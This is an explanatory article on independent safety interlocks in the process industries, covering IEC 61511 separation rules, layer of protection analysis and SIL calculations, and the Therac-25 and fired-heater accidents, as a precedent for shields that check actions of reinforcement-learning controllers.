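# Independent Safety Interlocks in Industry as a Precedent for Shields on Learned Policies

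## Control systems, safety interlocks and shields

A safety interlock is a device or logic that blocks or stops an operation unless stated conditions hold. For example, an interlock can keep a press from closing while its guard is open, or cut off a furnace's fuel when the liquid in its tubes stops flowing. Refineries, chemical plants and machine builders install interlocks alongside the ordinary control system, and specialists in functional safety (the engineering of automatic protection) have spent decades working out how separate the two should be. Machine learning researchers now use a similar arrangement, in which a component called a shield sits between a trained controller and the equipment and checks each action before it takes effect.

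### Running a plant and stopping it

A control system keeps a process at the targets its operators set. It continuously reads sensors, compares the readings with the targets and moves valves or motors to reduce any difference. In the process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals, engineers call this the basic process control system, or BPCS. The main international standard for protection in those industries is IEC 61511, set by the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its first edition (IEC, 2003) defined the BPCS as a system that makes the plant operate "in the desired manner" but performs no safety function with a rated reliability.

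Those functions belong to the safety instrumented system, or SIS. It consists of sensors, a logic solver (relays or a computer that turns readings into commands) and final elements such as shut-off valves. Each protective task of an SIS, such as closing the fuel valve on low flow, is a safety instrumented function, or SIF. When a SIF acts, engineers say the equipment trips. The trip puts the equipment in a safe state, in which the hazard is absent. In this state the equipment is often shut down and without power.

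Most of the time, a SIF of this kind doesn't have to act, because the flow stays above the limit and the valve stays open. An occasion on which it must act is called a demand. Under IEC's definition, if a function that waits for demands has failed, a hazard arises only when the process or the BPCS also fails. This requirement for two failures offers much less protection if a single fault can cause both.

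Plants had protective devices long before they had computers. The International Society of Automation (ISA), in a short history of the American standard, dates the use of relays for safety back almost a hundred years. Vendors brought out solid-state systems without software in the 1970s, and some plants began to use general-purpose programmable controllers for safety in the same decade. Programmable controllers made specially for safety followed in the early 1980s. A relay that cuts the fuel on low flow is a separate device from the controller that adjusts the flame, but once both jobs could run as programs on one device, engineers needed explicit reasons for keeping them apart.

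One reason is that the control system may be the source of the trouble. The British safety regulator, HSE, notes in *Control systems* that a control system failure can place a demand on a protective system. Ed Marszal, who runs the safety consultancy Kenexis and has contributed to the American standards committee since 1994, gives the example of a broken flow sensor. If the sensor caused the low flow, he says, "you can't magically expect that transmitter to start working again" in time to stop the consequences. The other reason is that companies typically design, install and manage a BPCS less rigorously than an SIS, as Roche and Summers (2018) observe in *Evolutionary Themes from ISA 84 to ISA 61511*. They add that published guidance had recognised the BPCS's limited value as a safeguard since the early 1990s.

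### The fired heater

A fired heater is a large box with burners inside it and tubes along its walls. A pump pushes a liquid through the tubes, and the flames make it hot enough for the next stage, such as a reactor or a distillation column. The liquid also cools the tubes. Below a certain minimum flow, it carries away too little heat, the metal overheats, and a tube under pressure can burst and empty its contents into the fire. A tube burst this way in November 2023 in a heater at a renewable diesel plant in Martinez, California. The heater had 11 burners and four parallel coils of tube, according to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) report *Fired Heater Tube Rupture and Fire at Marathon Martinez Renewables Facility* (2025). The tube metal normally ran at up to 780 °F and had a design limit of 1,120 °F.

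Marszal of Kenexis guesses that about half of all the input and output connections sold by SIS manufacturers are used on heaters. Marathon, which operates the Martinez plant, fits all its fired heaters with interlocks for loss of process flow and for fuel gas pressure that is too low or too high, its representative said in *Question 33*, a question-and-answer page from AFPM, an American refiners' association.

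When flow is low, the BPCS can turn the burners down to minimum fire, a flame too weak to damage the tubes, or a separate trip can shut off the fuel altogether. The trip is more reliable, but Marszal explains that operating companies prefer to avoid it because restarting is slow. The crew has to purge the firebox of unburnt gas and relight the burners in sequence, and by then the product may be off specification or a whole column may need restarting. Some companies therefore delay the trip and let the BPCS try minimum fire first. In Marszal's experience, the tubes can usually withstand the delay because they last for many minutes without flow, sometimes hours or even days. Engineers must estimate how long a particular heater can last, which Ahamad, Thakur and colleagues (2017) call the safety time in *Estimating Fired Heater Coils Safety Time using Transient Analysis*. The fuel must be off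 before that time runs out.

With such a delay in place, a pump failure goes like this:

1. The pump motor overloads and stops. Engineers call this the initiating event. The flow through the tubes falls while the burners go on firing.
2. The flow transmitter of the BPCS reads low, and the control logic moves the firing valve to its minimum-fire position. The operators try to start the spare pump. If it starts, the flow recovers, the BPCS turns the burners up again and nobody has to relight anything.
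3. The SIS has a flow sensor of its own, with its own limit. If that reading is still too low when the delay runs out, there is a demand on the low-flow SIF. It makes no difference whether the BPCS turned the burners down, failed to do so, or caused the loss of flow in the first place.
4. The logic solver trips the heater by closing a shut-off valve in the fuel line, separate from the firing valve in step 2. The main flames go out.
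5. The heater is now in its safe state, with no main fuel and with tubes that are cooling. It stays there until people restore the flow, purge the firebox and relight.

Minimum fire and the trip are both protection layers, so either one can keep a failed pump from causing a burst tube. The Martinez design left the gas to the small pilot flames on during a low-flow trip, so its safe state still included some fire. *Prevention of Tube Rupture*, from the engineering consultancy Becht, gives an example for reactor feed furnaces in which the cut to minimum fire is itself an SIS action. Losing either the oil or the hydrogen flow brings the burners down to minimum fires or pilots, and losing both puts the fires out. The same cut in firing can therefore belong to the BPCS at one site and to the SIS at another, depending on the equipment that carries it out and how carefully that equipment is maintained.

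On 21 August 2017, the circulation pump of a refinery furnace in Rotterdam tripped on motor overload at 20:05, according to *Xylene Column Reboiler Tube Rupture and Major Fire* (Marsh, 2022). The standby pump was out for maintenance, which the control room operator did not know. Someone overrode the low-flow trip at a local panel, and at 20:29 the crew restarted the furnace with no liquid circulating. Fire broke out at 21:22, and almost 110 tonnes of hydrocarbons drained into the firebox. No one was hurt, but the unit stood idle for about a year, according to *A safety device can't protect you if it is bypassed!* (American Institute of Chemical Engineers, 2025). Neither account mentions a fault in the trip itself, which was out of service because of a bypass, the deliberate suspension of a safety function.

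In the Martinez fire, an open valve defeated the low-flow trip without anyone using a bypass switch. The manual valve, which should have been closed, let much of the liquid leave the line downstream of the SIS flow meter and go around the heater. The meter kept indicating adequate flow, so the heater did not trip. Two of the four lit burners also had their air inlets covered, and unburnt fuel ignited higher up, among the tubes. The tube metal reached 1,710 °F. The staff could have shut the heater down from the control room, but they sent an operator to turn off individual burners by hand, and he was standing beside the heater when the tube burst. He suffered third-degree burns to over 80 percent of his body. CSB also found that Marathon had looked for flow diversions of this kind after a similar accident in 2018 at another of its refineries, but had missed this one. A low-flow trip responds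 to the flow at one meter, so its designers have to make sure that the flow there matches the flow in the tubes.

### The standards

Formal rules for all this came late. When someone proposed a standard to the International Society of Automation in the early 1980s, the industry had, by ISA's account, no agreed way to determine the performance a safety system needed. The first edition, known as ISA 84, appeared in February 1996, and the US workplace safety regulator later recognised it as good engineering practice. Meanwhile, the International Electrotechnical Commission was writing IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems in any industry. Its software part dates from 1998, and IEC (2010) replaced that text with a second edition. IEC 61511, the version for the process industries, followed in 2003 and drew on the American standard. According to Roche and Summers, the American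 committee adopted the international text in 2004 with one added clause, then adopted the 2016 second edition unchanged and dropped the number 84. That second edition, with a 2017 amendment, is still current in the set that IEC (2026) put on sale in February. Machine builders use ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061, which also derives from IEC 61508. IEC (2025) put a further amendment of IEC 62061 to a vote that ran until January 2026. A third edition of IEC 61508 is in preparation. Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-2 ED3* lists 13 November 2026 for the close of voting on part 2, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the likely publication date.

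### A trained policy on the fuel valve

A learned policy, meaning a controller whose mapping from observations to actions came from training, could replace the firing logic in the BPCS. Research on shields usually uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and over many episodes learns a policy that maximises the expected reward. For the heater, the observations might be the flow, the outlet temperature and the tube metal temperatures, and the action would be a new position for the firing valve every few seconds. The reward could favour a steady outlet temperature and low fuel use. The pump, the tubes and the SIS could all stay as they are.

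Such a policy may well run the heater better than the old logic did, but it isn't guaranteed to protect the tubes. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, states that reinforcement learning provides no safety guarantees, either during training or after release. Training requires trying actions whose consequences are still uncertain. Subtracting reward for unsafe actions helps, but the finished policy may still choose one. A policy trained almost entirely with the pump running would have little experience to draw on in the first minute after the pump stops.

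A shield is a component outside the learned policy that checks each proposed action and blocks or replaces those that would break a safety specification. With post-shielding, the policy proposes an action and the shield replaces it with a safe one only if it is unsafe. If the flow has dropped below the minimum and the policy calls for the firing valve to be 60 percent open, the shield sends the minimum-fire position to the valve instead. With pre-shielding, the shield gives the policy a list of safe actions beforehand, and the policy chooses freely among them. When the flow is low, the list would contain only the lowest valve settings.

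The specification is independent of the policy's training objective. It might state that the burners never fire above the minimum without sufficient flow, and it would contain nothing about product quality or fuel cost. A BPCS and an SIS divide their work in much the same way. Developers derive the shield in advance from the specification and a model of the environment, and they must also plan for states in which the shield cannot guarantee safety. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests a fixed fallback action for these states, such as braking or landing. For the heater, the obvious fallback is to close the fuel valve. A drone in mid-air has no equally simple fallback, because it must keep flying under control until it is on the ground. IEC noted in 2003 that in industrial processes, too, a safe state sometimes lasts only while something continues to control the process.

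A shield checks every action, which on the heater means every few seconds, whereas a low-flow trip may go years without a demand. A shield may also be just extra code in the computer that runs the policy, using the same flow meter and controlling the same firing valve. In that form it resembles the minimum-fire logic of step 2 more than the trip of step 4. Its designers could instead give it its own sensor, processor and shut-off valve. The definition of a shield allows either design, but in the process industries the choice between them is a central concern.

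Some of the industrial reasons for separation seem to apply to shields almost unchanged. A learned policy, like a BPCS, can cause the situation that its safeguard has to deal with, and if the policy and the shield share a faulty flow meter, both will get wrong readings. But the industrial case also depends on experience with pumps, relays and valves, whose failures engineers have counted for decades, and on control logic that stays the same until someone changes it. It is less clear what takes the place of that experience when the controller is trained.

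## What process standards require to be kept separate

IEC 61511 leaves the design of the basic process control system (BPCS) largely to the company that runs the plant. The company can install a simple feedback loop or an elaborate optimiser, because the standard's separation rules, in clause 11.2 of part 1, concern only the harm that the BPCS could do to the safety instrumented system (SIS). The 2003 text is free to read because India adopted it word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009). India also adopted the official guidance word for word, as the Bureau's *Functional safety* (2008).

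### The rules of clause 11.2

Under Clause 11.2.4, a company can either build the BPCS to the standard or make it separate and independent enough that it cannot compromise the SIS. Companies normally choose the second option because an SIS has to meet more robust requirements, which, according to the guidance, are not intended for the BPCS. The two systems may still exchange operating information, and they may share devices if the designers can show that a BPCS failure would leave the safety functions intact.

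Clause 11.2.2 applies when an SIS also performs non-safety functions. All hardware and software that could harm a safety function, in normal operation or after a fault, then counts as part of the SIS and must meet the requirements for the highest safety integrity level (SIL) involved. The four SILs are bands of required reliability, and SIL 4 is the strictest. Clause 11.2.3 applies similar reasoning to safety functions of different SILs that share equipment.

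Suppose a single controller runs both the low-flow trip and the firing logic of the fired heater. If a bug in the firing logic could stall the processor, the firing logic belongs to the SIS, and the company must develop, test and modify it to the same standard as the trip. The company can avoid this by showing what a note to the clause calls adequate independence, which means that neither a failure of an ordinary function nor programming access to the ordinary software can cause a dangerous failure of a safety function. The condition on programming access matters each time engineers load a new version of the firing logic. It would matter equally if they loaded a retrained policy onto a computer that also ran its shield.

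Clause 11.2.10 deals with shared devices. A device in a safety function must not also serve the BPCS if its failure would both upset the control and cause a demand on that same safety function. The only exception is for designers who have carried out an analysis and confirmed that the overall risk is acceptable. The Bureau of Indian Standards' guidance works through an example with a tank that has one level sensor, which serves both the level controller and a high-level trip:

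1. The sensor fails and gives a reading below the controller's target.
2. The controller responds to the low reading by opening the inlet valve.
3. The tank fills past the trip limit.
4. The trip reads the same sensor, so it does not detect the high level and the valve stays open.

The guidance also gives a way to calculate what sharing costs. The total hazard rate is the rate of dangerous failures of the shared equipment plus the hazard rate from all other demands. Some round numbers, chosen only for illustration, show how much the first term can matter. Take a flow sensor on the heater that fails dangerously once in 100 years, other causes of low flow that occur once in 10 years, and a trip that fails to act on 1 percent of demands. With separate sensors that never fail together, a failure of the control sensor is just one more demand:

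(0.1 + 0.01) × 0.01 = 0.0011 hazardous events a year, or about one in 900 years.

With a shared sensor, each dangerous sensor failure leads straight to the hazard, because the trip cannot respond to it:

0.01 + (0.1 × 0.01) = 0.011 hazardous events a year, or about one in 90 years.

Sharing the sensor makes the hazard ten times as frequent, even though the sensor is no worse. Another independent layer would reduce the first term. Under the guidance, a shared device is therefore acceptable if its dangerous failure rate, multiplied by the failure probability of the other independent layers, meets the company's risk criteria. Self-diagnosis in the sensor can also help if the SIS still has time to reach the safe state. According to the guidance, meeting the criteria with a shared sensor is difficult in practice even for SIL 1, and a safety function at SIL 2 or above will normally need its own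 sensors. The guidance gives the same advice about valves.

Clause 11.2.7 requires the SIS to hold the process in the safe state after a trip until someone initiates a reset, unless the safety specification directs otherwise. Without this rule, an SIS might restart the process by itself as soon as the reading returned to normal. On the heater, that could send fuel into a firebox that nobody had purged or relit. Under the guidance, restarting should normally require a manual action by the operator once the cause of the trip has gone.

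Clause 11.2.8 calls for a manual means of shutdown, such as an emergency stop button, that operates the SIS's final elements without going through the logic solver. An operator could then close the heater's fuel valve even if the safety computer had crashed. The specification may also provide otherwise here, for example because a process needs an orderly shutdown sequence. The guidance then allows the button to go through the logic solver if the team that analysed the hazards agrees. Under a related rule in clause 11.3, an alarm belongs to the SIS if the response to a detected fault depends on an operator acting on that alarm.

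IEC's *Functional safety* (2020), a technical report on how the 2016 edition differs from this text, has headings for five changes to clause 11:

- the number of hardware faults that a safety function must tolerate
- security risks
- safety manuals
- the response to detected faults
- limits on communication with field devices.

The separation of BPCS and SIS has no heading of its own, which suggests that these rules carried over in substance. Security and field communication are relevant to separation because both concern ways that something outside the SIS could affect it. The set that IEC put on sale in February 2026 contains no newer edition. A later listing of IEC's *Functional safety* (2026), dated 30 June, gives the same length of 1,411 pages, so it is probably the same collection.

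### Independence without distance

None of these clauses requires the two systems to be in different cabinets or to come from different suppliers. Under the Bureau of Indian Standards' guidance, physical separation may be unnecessary if the equipment and procedures protect the SIS from BPCS failures and from work on the BPCS, such as maintenance or modification. Designers still generally separate the sensors, final elements, logic solvers and wiring to achieve independence.

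Separate equipment can still fail together when one event or flaw disables several parts, which engineers call a common cause failure. The guidance lists plugged instrument lines, corrosion, software errors, power supplies and human errors among the causes. For example, a plant might buy its two pressure sensors from different manufacturers but connect both to the process through the same type of fitting. If that type of fitting tends to plug, using different manufacturers adds little protection.

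Designers also have to choose between identical and diverse equipment for the two systems. Identical equipment in separate units protects against random failures, such as a worn-out component, and technicians make fewer mistakes maintaining it than they might with unfamiliar devices. Diverse equipment also reduces the chance that one design flaw will disable both systems, which is especially important at SIL 3 and SIL 4. However, the guidance accepts identical equipment up to SIL 3 if the designers have considered common causes of failure and made them less likely.

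Some connections between the systems improve safety. If the SIS sends its sensor readings to the BPCS, the BPCS can compare them with its own and reveal a faulty sensor before a demand occurs. If the SIS has three sensors, the BPCS can control on the middle reading, so that one bad sensor no longer disturbs the process and there are fewer demands on the trip. Both arrangements need suitable isolators to stop a BPCS fault from travelling back into the safety circuit.

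Where the BPCS and the SIS share a valve, the safety action must override the control action. The usual method is to connect the SIS to a solenoid valve between the control valve's positioner (the device that sets its opening) and the actuator that moves it. When the SIS trips, the solenoid valve removes the actuator's power, whatever position the BPCS commands. This protects against a wrong command from the BPCS, but not against the shared valve jamming open.

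Most of the trips described so far act when power is lost, so a cut wire shuts the plant down and everyone notices. Other trips need power to act, and a technician who disconnects the wrong cable may disable the safety function without any sign. Designers therefore normally give these trips their own cables and junction boxes. Clause 11.2.11 of the Bureau of Indian Standards' text requires these circuits to detect a broken connection or lost power and to have a backup supply.

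### Four architectures and five reasons

For the logic solver, the main practical issue is how much the safety computer may have in common with the control computer. The 61508 Association, a group devoted to the parent standard, describes four architectures in *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), its guide for companies that buy combined systems. In each successive architecture, the two computers have more in common.

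| Architecture | Logic solvers | Connection between BPCS and SIS | Engineering workstation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Separate, often from different suppliers | None | Separate |
| Interfaced | Separate | A simple data link | Separate |
| Integrated | Separate, sometimes with similar hardware | A common network | Separate or shared |
| Common | One logic solver for both, sometimes with separate processors inside | Within one device; input and output modules may share a rack | Most likely shared |

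Older safety systems were typically air-gapped. By 2017 integrated systems were becoming more widespread, but there were still few common ones. The Association notes that products of all four kinds hold third-party certificates to IEC 61508. In integrated and common products, suppliers keep control and safety functions separate by using diverse hardware and software, separate processors and dedicated safety modules. They also send safety messages over a "black channel", in which the safety devices check each message themselves instead of relying on the network between them to do so.

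The Association gives five reasons for separating the BPCS from the SIS, and considers how well the more integrated designs satisfy each one:

1. **Fewer failures in common.** With an air gap, the two systems probably come from different vendors and design teams, which gives some assurance without anyone having to prove it. With a single vendor, somebody has to address common causes explicitly and an outside body has to certify the result. Integrated designs do still allow the two controllers to sit in different places, away from the same fire or heat.
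2. **Freedom to change the BPCS.** Engineers change a BPCS far more often than an SIS. An integrated system is about as good as an air-gapped one here. A common system is harder to manage because both programs may run on the same processor.
3. **Easier validation and assessment.** One contractor often builds both halves of an integrated or common system. The Association therefore asks for separate safety documents and test procedures, and preferably separate engineers.
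4. **Security.** Risks from cyberattack rise with integration, and a shared workstation is a particular difficulty.
5. **Less analysis.** Separate systems need less work to show that each is properly designed and managed. Common systems may need extra study of how staff will operate and maintain them.

The official guidance of 2003 gave only four reasons, the last of which concerned who could change the programs on a combined system. The Association broadened that reason to cover security and added the fifth. Most of the list concerns people and procedures, and only the first reason is mainly about equipment failure. The second would probably matter more for a learned policy, because every retraining changes the controller.

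A certified integrated product with deliberate diversity may come with better evidence about common-cause failures than two products that merely have different makers, and the Association says that common designs offer more self-diagnosis. But the certificate covers only the product, and the company still has to keep control and safety separate on site for as long as the plant runs. If the same team writes, modifies and tests both programs, it may put the same misunderstanding into both. The Association concludes that a common architecture may have advantages in some circumstances, but that it may require "significant additional organisational and technical measures".

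### Therac-25

Therac-25 radiation therapy machines, made by the Canadian state company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' documents. IEC 61511 came later and doesn't apply to medical equipment, but its clause 11.2 addresses the choice AECL made, which was to give the control computer most of the work of the interlocks.

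The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays, and a turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each. In electron mode, magnets on the turntable spread the beam to a safe concentration. In X-ray mode, the electrons struck a target to produce X-rays, which then passed through a filter. The filter absorbed much of the X-rays' strength, so this mode needed about 100 times as much beam current. A third turntable position, meant to be used with no beam, held a mirror and a light for lining up the patient. The basic danger was therefore running a strong beam with the wrong equipment in front of it.

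AECL and a French partner, CGR, had earlier built the Therac-6 and Therac-20 by adding computers to existing machines. Leveson and Turner write that the computer "merely added convenience" in those models, and the hardware could work without it. The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the spreading of the electron beam. For the Therac-25, AECL decided not to duplicate all of these devices. Software positioned the turntable and also checked its position, using signals from three small switches.

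AECL's March 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It included computer failures caused by faulty hardware or random disturbances. It gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ without justification.

In March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She quickly corrected the entry and started the treatment. The prescription was 180 rads, an ordinary dose, but later simulations suggested that the patient had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, on a spot about a centimetre across. He died five months later. In April the same operator made the same quick correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

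Leveson and Turner trace both overdoses to a timing error. One software routine took the first entry and set up the beam for X-rays, which included waiting about 8 seconds for the magnets. If the operator edited the entry fast enough, this routine missed the correction. Another routine read the corrected entry and turned the turntable to the electron position. The software apparently didn't check whether the two settings matched. Like the level sensor in the tank, the chambers that measured the dose read far too low just when the hazard was present. They couldn't handle such a dense beam, so the screen showed an underdose. An interlock did cut off the beam, but only after about 0.3 seconds.

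The Therac-20 contained the same programming error. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on one, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class began, sometimes three times a week. After hearing about Tyler, he found that certain editing sequences triggered the same bug and caused the trips. The Therac-20's independent circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the error was just a nuisance. This is probably as direct a comparison as accident records can provide, since both machines had the same fault and only the one without the independent circuits harmed anyone. The circuits also hid the bug, because staff had treated the blown fuses as an annoyance for as long as the centre had owned the machine.

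A different error, in a safety check, caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The software checked the turntable before treatment only if a shared variable was not zero. The program added one to this variable on each of several hundred passes during setup, but the variable was a single byte, which can hold no number above 255. On every 256th pass it returned to zero, and the software skipped the check. The operator pressed the "set" button during one of these passes, and the beam came on with the turntable still in the mirror position. The patient should have received 86 rads but may have received 8,000 to 10,000, and he died in April from complications of the overdose. The check had failed because of a variable it shared with the program it was meant to guard. Leveson and Turner could not establish which errors caused the other three overdoses, although US regulators suspected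 that the one in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985 had the same cause.

The machine also made it too easy to continue after a fault. For many malfunctions it only paused, and the operator could resume by pressing one key, up to five times in a row. In Hamilton, the operator did this repeatedly because the screen indicated that the patient had received no dose. Canada's radiation regulator later asked AECL to make dose-rate faults suspend treatment, which would have forced a complete reset, but AECL only reduced the permitted restarts from five to three. *Therac-25 Accidents* (2024), a medical physicist's account, lists the failure to shut down permanently among the causes of the two deaths it describes. Pressing the key was a kind of manual reset, so it might have met the wording of a rule like 11.2.7, but it did not meet the guidance's condition that someone must first correct the cause of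 the trip.

After the Hamilton accident, an independent consultant, the Canadian regulator and the clinic's lawyer each recommended a separate device to verify the turntable's position. AECL didn't install one at the time. Its engineers suspected a faulty switch but could not reproduce the failure, and they redesigned the switch system. AECL then told hospitals that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. Four of the six overdoses came after that claim. A position check alone might not have prevented the two in Tyler, because the turntable was in the right position for the corrected prescription but the beam was wrong.

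The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the machine defective in February 1987 and asked AECL to recommend that hospitals stop using it for routine treatment. The FDA concluded that software alone could not assure safe operation and demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL's changes included this interlock, the separate position sensor and a circuit that would stop the beam after a single dangerously strong pulse. This circuit measured the radiation itself, so it could protect against many faults, including undiscovered ones. According to Leveson and Turner, Ed Miller of the FDA later wrote that the agency could not be certain it had found every software problem, but he was confident that the added safety features would prevent catastrophic consequences.

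Miller's argument is the strongest for applying the industrial rules to a learned policy. Nobody could list all the ways the Therac-25's program might fail, and a trained network is unlikely to be easier to examine. A separate interlock can work without such a list if it measures the hazard and acts in time. Leveson and Turner advise engineers not to remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. They also insist that the software was only one factor in the accidents. For example, AECL did not follow up early reports of injuries, and it told hospitals that an overdose was impossible.

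Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, found that companies in many industries were still replacing hardware interlocks with software, and that software often controlled the interlocks that remained. She also wrote that, in her experience, nearly all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, which the code correctly implements. This limits what separation can achieve, because an independent safety system can have flawed requirements too. For example, the low-flow trip at Martinez could not detect diverted liquid.

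## How much risk reduction each layer may claim

Even well-separated safeguards can be too weak for the hazard, so a company also has to estimate how often harm would occur despite all of them. Many process companies use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a short calculation that assigns a number to every safeguard. Chemical companies developed LOPA internally in the 1990s, and the first textbook appeared in 2001. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) recall in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* that some companies wanted it as a defence against early standards that would have required a SIF of a set strength for a given consequence, with little regard for the plant's other safeguards. Bridges and Dowell were the textbook's principal authors, so their criticisms of how companies now use the method carry some weight. LOPA is optional under IEC 61511 (2016), which describes it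 in the guidance annexes of Part 3 alongside event trees, risk graphs and other methods.

### Multiplying the layers

An analyst takes one scenario at a time, with one initiating event, one harmful outcome and the protection layers between them. The calculation is a single product:

frequency of harm = frequency of the initiating event × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

Each PFD is the probability that a layer fails when a demand occurs, and 1/PFD is the layer's risk reduction factor. Only the first term is a frequency. Bridges and colleagues often see analysts include a second frequency, which gives a meaningless result in events per year squared.

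Suppose, with invented figures, that the loop controlling the flow through the fired heater's tubes fails dangerously 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. The low-flow trip has a PFD of 0.005, so it fails on one demand in 200. The expected frequency of burst tubes is then

0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 a year, or one in 2,000 years.

If the heater also has an independent minimum-fire layer with a PFD of 0.1, the frequency falls to

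0.1 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.00005 a year, or one in 20,000 years.

The company compares this result with the frequency it will tolerate. If its limit were one burst tube in 5,000 years, or 0.0002 a year, the trip alone would not meet it, but the trip and minimum fire together would. Without minimum fire, the trip would need a PFD of 0.002, which might require extra sensors and valves. Companies therefore have a financial reason to claim credit for layers they already own.

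The product is valid only if the layers fail independently. The probability that two layers both fail is the probability that the first fails multiplied by the probability that the second fails *given that the first has failed*. LOPA uses the second layer's ordinary PFD instead, which is correct only if the first failure doesn't make the second more likely. The initiating event also must not weaken the layers that respond to it.

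Suppose that the heater has no minimum-fire layer and that the control loop and the trip share a flow transmitter, which causes 30 percent of the loop's failures. In those cases the trip has the same wrong reading and cannot act, so its PFD is 1:

- Transmitter failures: 0.1 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.03 a year
- All other loop failures: 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.005 = 0.00035 a year

The total is about 0.03 burst tubes a year, or one every 33 years. This is about 60 times the 0.0005 an analyst would calculate without noticing the shared transmitter.

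Bridges and colleagues call independence the most important rule of LOPA. If the layers aren't independent, they say, analysts must use an event tree or a fault tree, methods that trace combinations of failures and can account for shared parts. They describe companies that break the rule by treating one SIF as two in their calculations. A SIF with two sensors, one logic solver and two valves becomes two SIFs, each with one sensor and one valve. Multiplying their PFDs gives a lower figure than the original calculation, but only because it leaves out the shared logic solver and anything that could disable both sensors or both valves.

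The other factors analysts include in the product can also break the rule. In one of the paper's examples, a water pipe in Houston freezes if its electric heating loses power in freezing weather. If power fails once a year and the weather is freezing 2 percent of the time, the product is 0.02 frozen pipes a year. But freezing weather causes some of the power failures, so the true figure is higher.

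Some companies also multiply by the probability that anyone is close enough to be hurt, which might be 0.1 for a remote area. Bridges and colleagues advise using 1 if operators go to the area in response to an alarm. In the Martinez fire, for example, the operator was beside the heater only because his colleagues had sent him to deal with the problem. Analysts are also tempted to use such factors to "cook" a result when it is too high, and Bridges and colleagues recommend leaving most of them out.

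### Safety integrity levels

The target for the SIF is the required risk reduction that the other layers do not provide, and it falls into one of the four SIL bands. The third column of the table gives the corresponding limits for functions that must work continuously, such as a control loop whose failure leads directly to harm.

| SIL | Average PFD | Dangerous failures per hour (continuous operation) | Risk reduction factor |
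|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The heater trip has a PFD of 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 band. To meet the invented limit of one burst tube in 5,000 years, the heater would need a SIL 2 trip if it had no minimum-fire layer. With that layer, a SIL 1 trip with a PFD of 0.02 would be enough.

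Probability of failure on demand (PFD) suits functions that rarely have to act. HSE's guidance on control systems puts the boundary at one demand a year, and functions with more frequent demands need a different calculation.

According to *Identifying Independent Protection Layers*, a chapter of the 2001 textbook, a SIL 1 function usually has one sensor, one logic processor and one final element, while a SIL 3 function has several of each. A company can also combine a SIL 1 and a SIL 2 system to satisfy the need for SIL 3, according to a note in the Bureau of Indian Standards' text. This follows from multiplying their PFDs, which again requires the systems to be independent.

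SIL 4 is rare in process plants. Under the standard, companies should avoid it where reasonably practicable, because such performance is hard to achieve and maintain over a plant's life. If a company concludes from its analysis that it needs SIL 4, it should consider making the process itself safer or adding other layers. If it still wants a SIL 4 function, it must either demonstrate the performance explicitly by analysis and testing, or have extensive operating experience with the components and enough data on their failures.

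### Two ceilings on the control system

In a LOPA, the BPCS can be the cause of a demand, for example when the heater's flow loop fails, or a protection layer, as when it turns the burners down. IEC 61511 limits the credit for both roles unless the company has built the BPCS to the standard.

Under clause 8.2.2, the company may not assume that a basic process control system (BPCS) fails dangerously less than once per 100,000 hours, or a little over 11 years. Most companies round this rate to 0.1 a year. When the BPCS serves as a protection layer, the company may claim a risk reduction factor of at most 10 for it, which means a probability of failure on demand no lower than 0.1. The 2003 edition required the factor to be below 10, and the 2016 edition allows exactly 10.

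Both ceilings coincide with the threshold of SIL 1, which begins at 10⁻⁵ failures per hour for continuous operation and at a risk reduction factor of 10 for functions that act on demand. Ed Marszal of Kenexis explains that a company claiming a better failure rate is in effect claiming a SIL 1 controller, and then has to design, operate and test the loop to SIL 1 requirements.

The 2016 edition also lets a company claim at most two BPCS layers in a single scenario, or one if a BPCS failure starts the scenario. Marszal of Kenexis applies this to a heater whose BPCS runs both a high-temperature alarm on the tubes and a minimum-fire action. The alarm's credit is limited because it works only if an operator responds. The company may count both layers if the feed pump fails, but only one if the flow control loop fails. That one probably can't be minimum fire, which normally uses the same flow sensor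 as the failed loop. The earlier calculation with a minimum-fire layer therefore holds only if that layer has its own flow sensor.

Strict independence would allow only one use of the BPCS per scenario. Marszal and his colleagues on the standards committee thought this too restrictive, and he uses fault trees to defend the limit of two. If two BPCS layers have separate sensors, input cards, output cards and final elements, and share only the central processor, they can together reach a risk reduction factor of 100. Three such layers cannot reach 1,000, because the shared processor limits the total risk reduction.

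Some invented figures make the argument concrete. Let each layer's own parts fail on 9 percent of demands and the shared processor on 0.2 percent:

- Two layers: 0.002 + 0.09² ≈ 0.010, a factor of about 100
- Three layers: 0.002 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.003, a factor of about 370

The third layer reduces risk much less than you would expect from its own PFD, and a fourth would reduce it even less, because the combined PFD cannot fall below 0.002.

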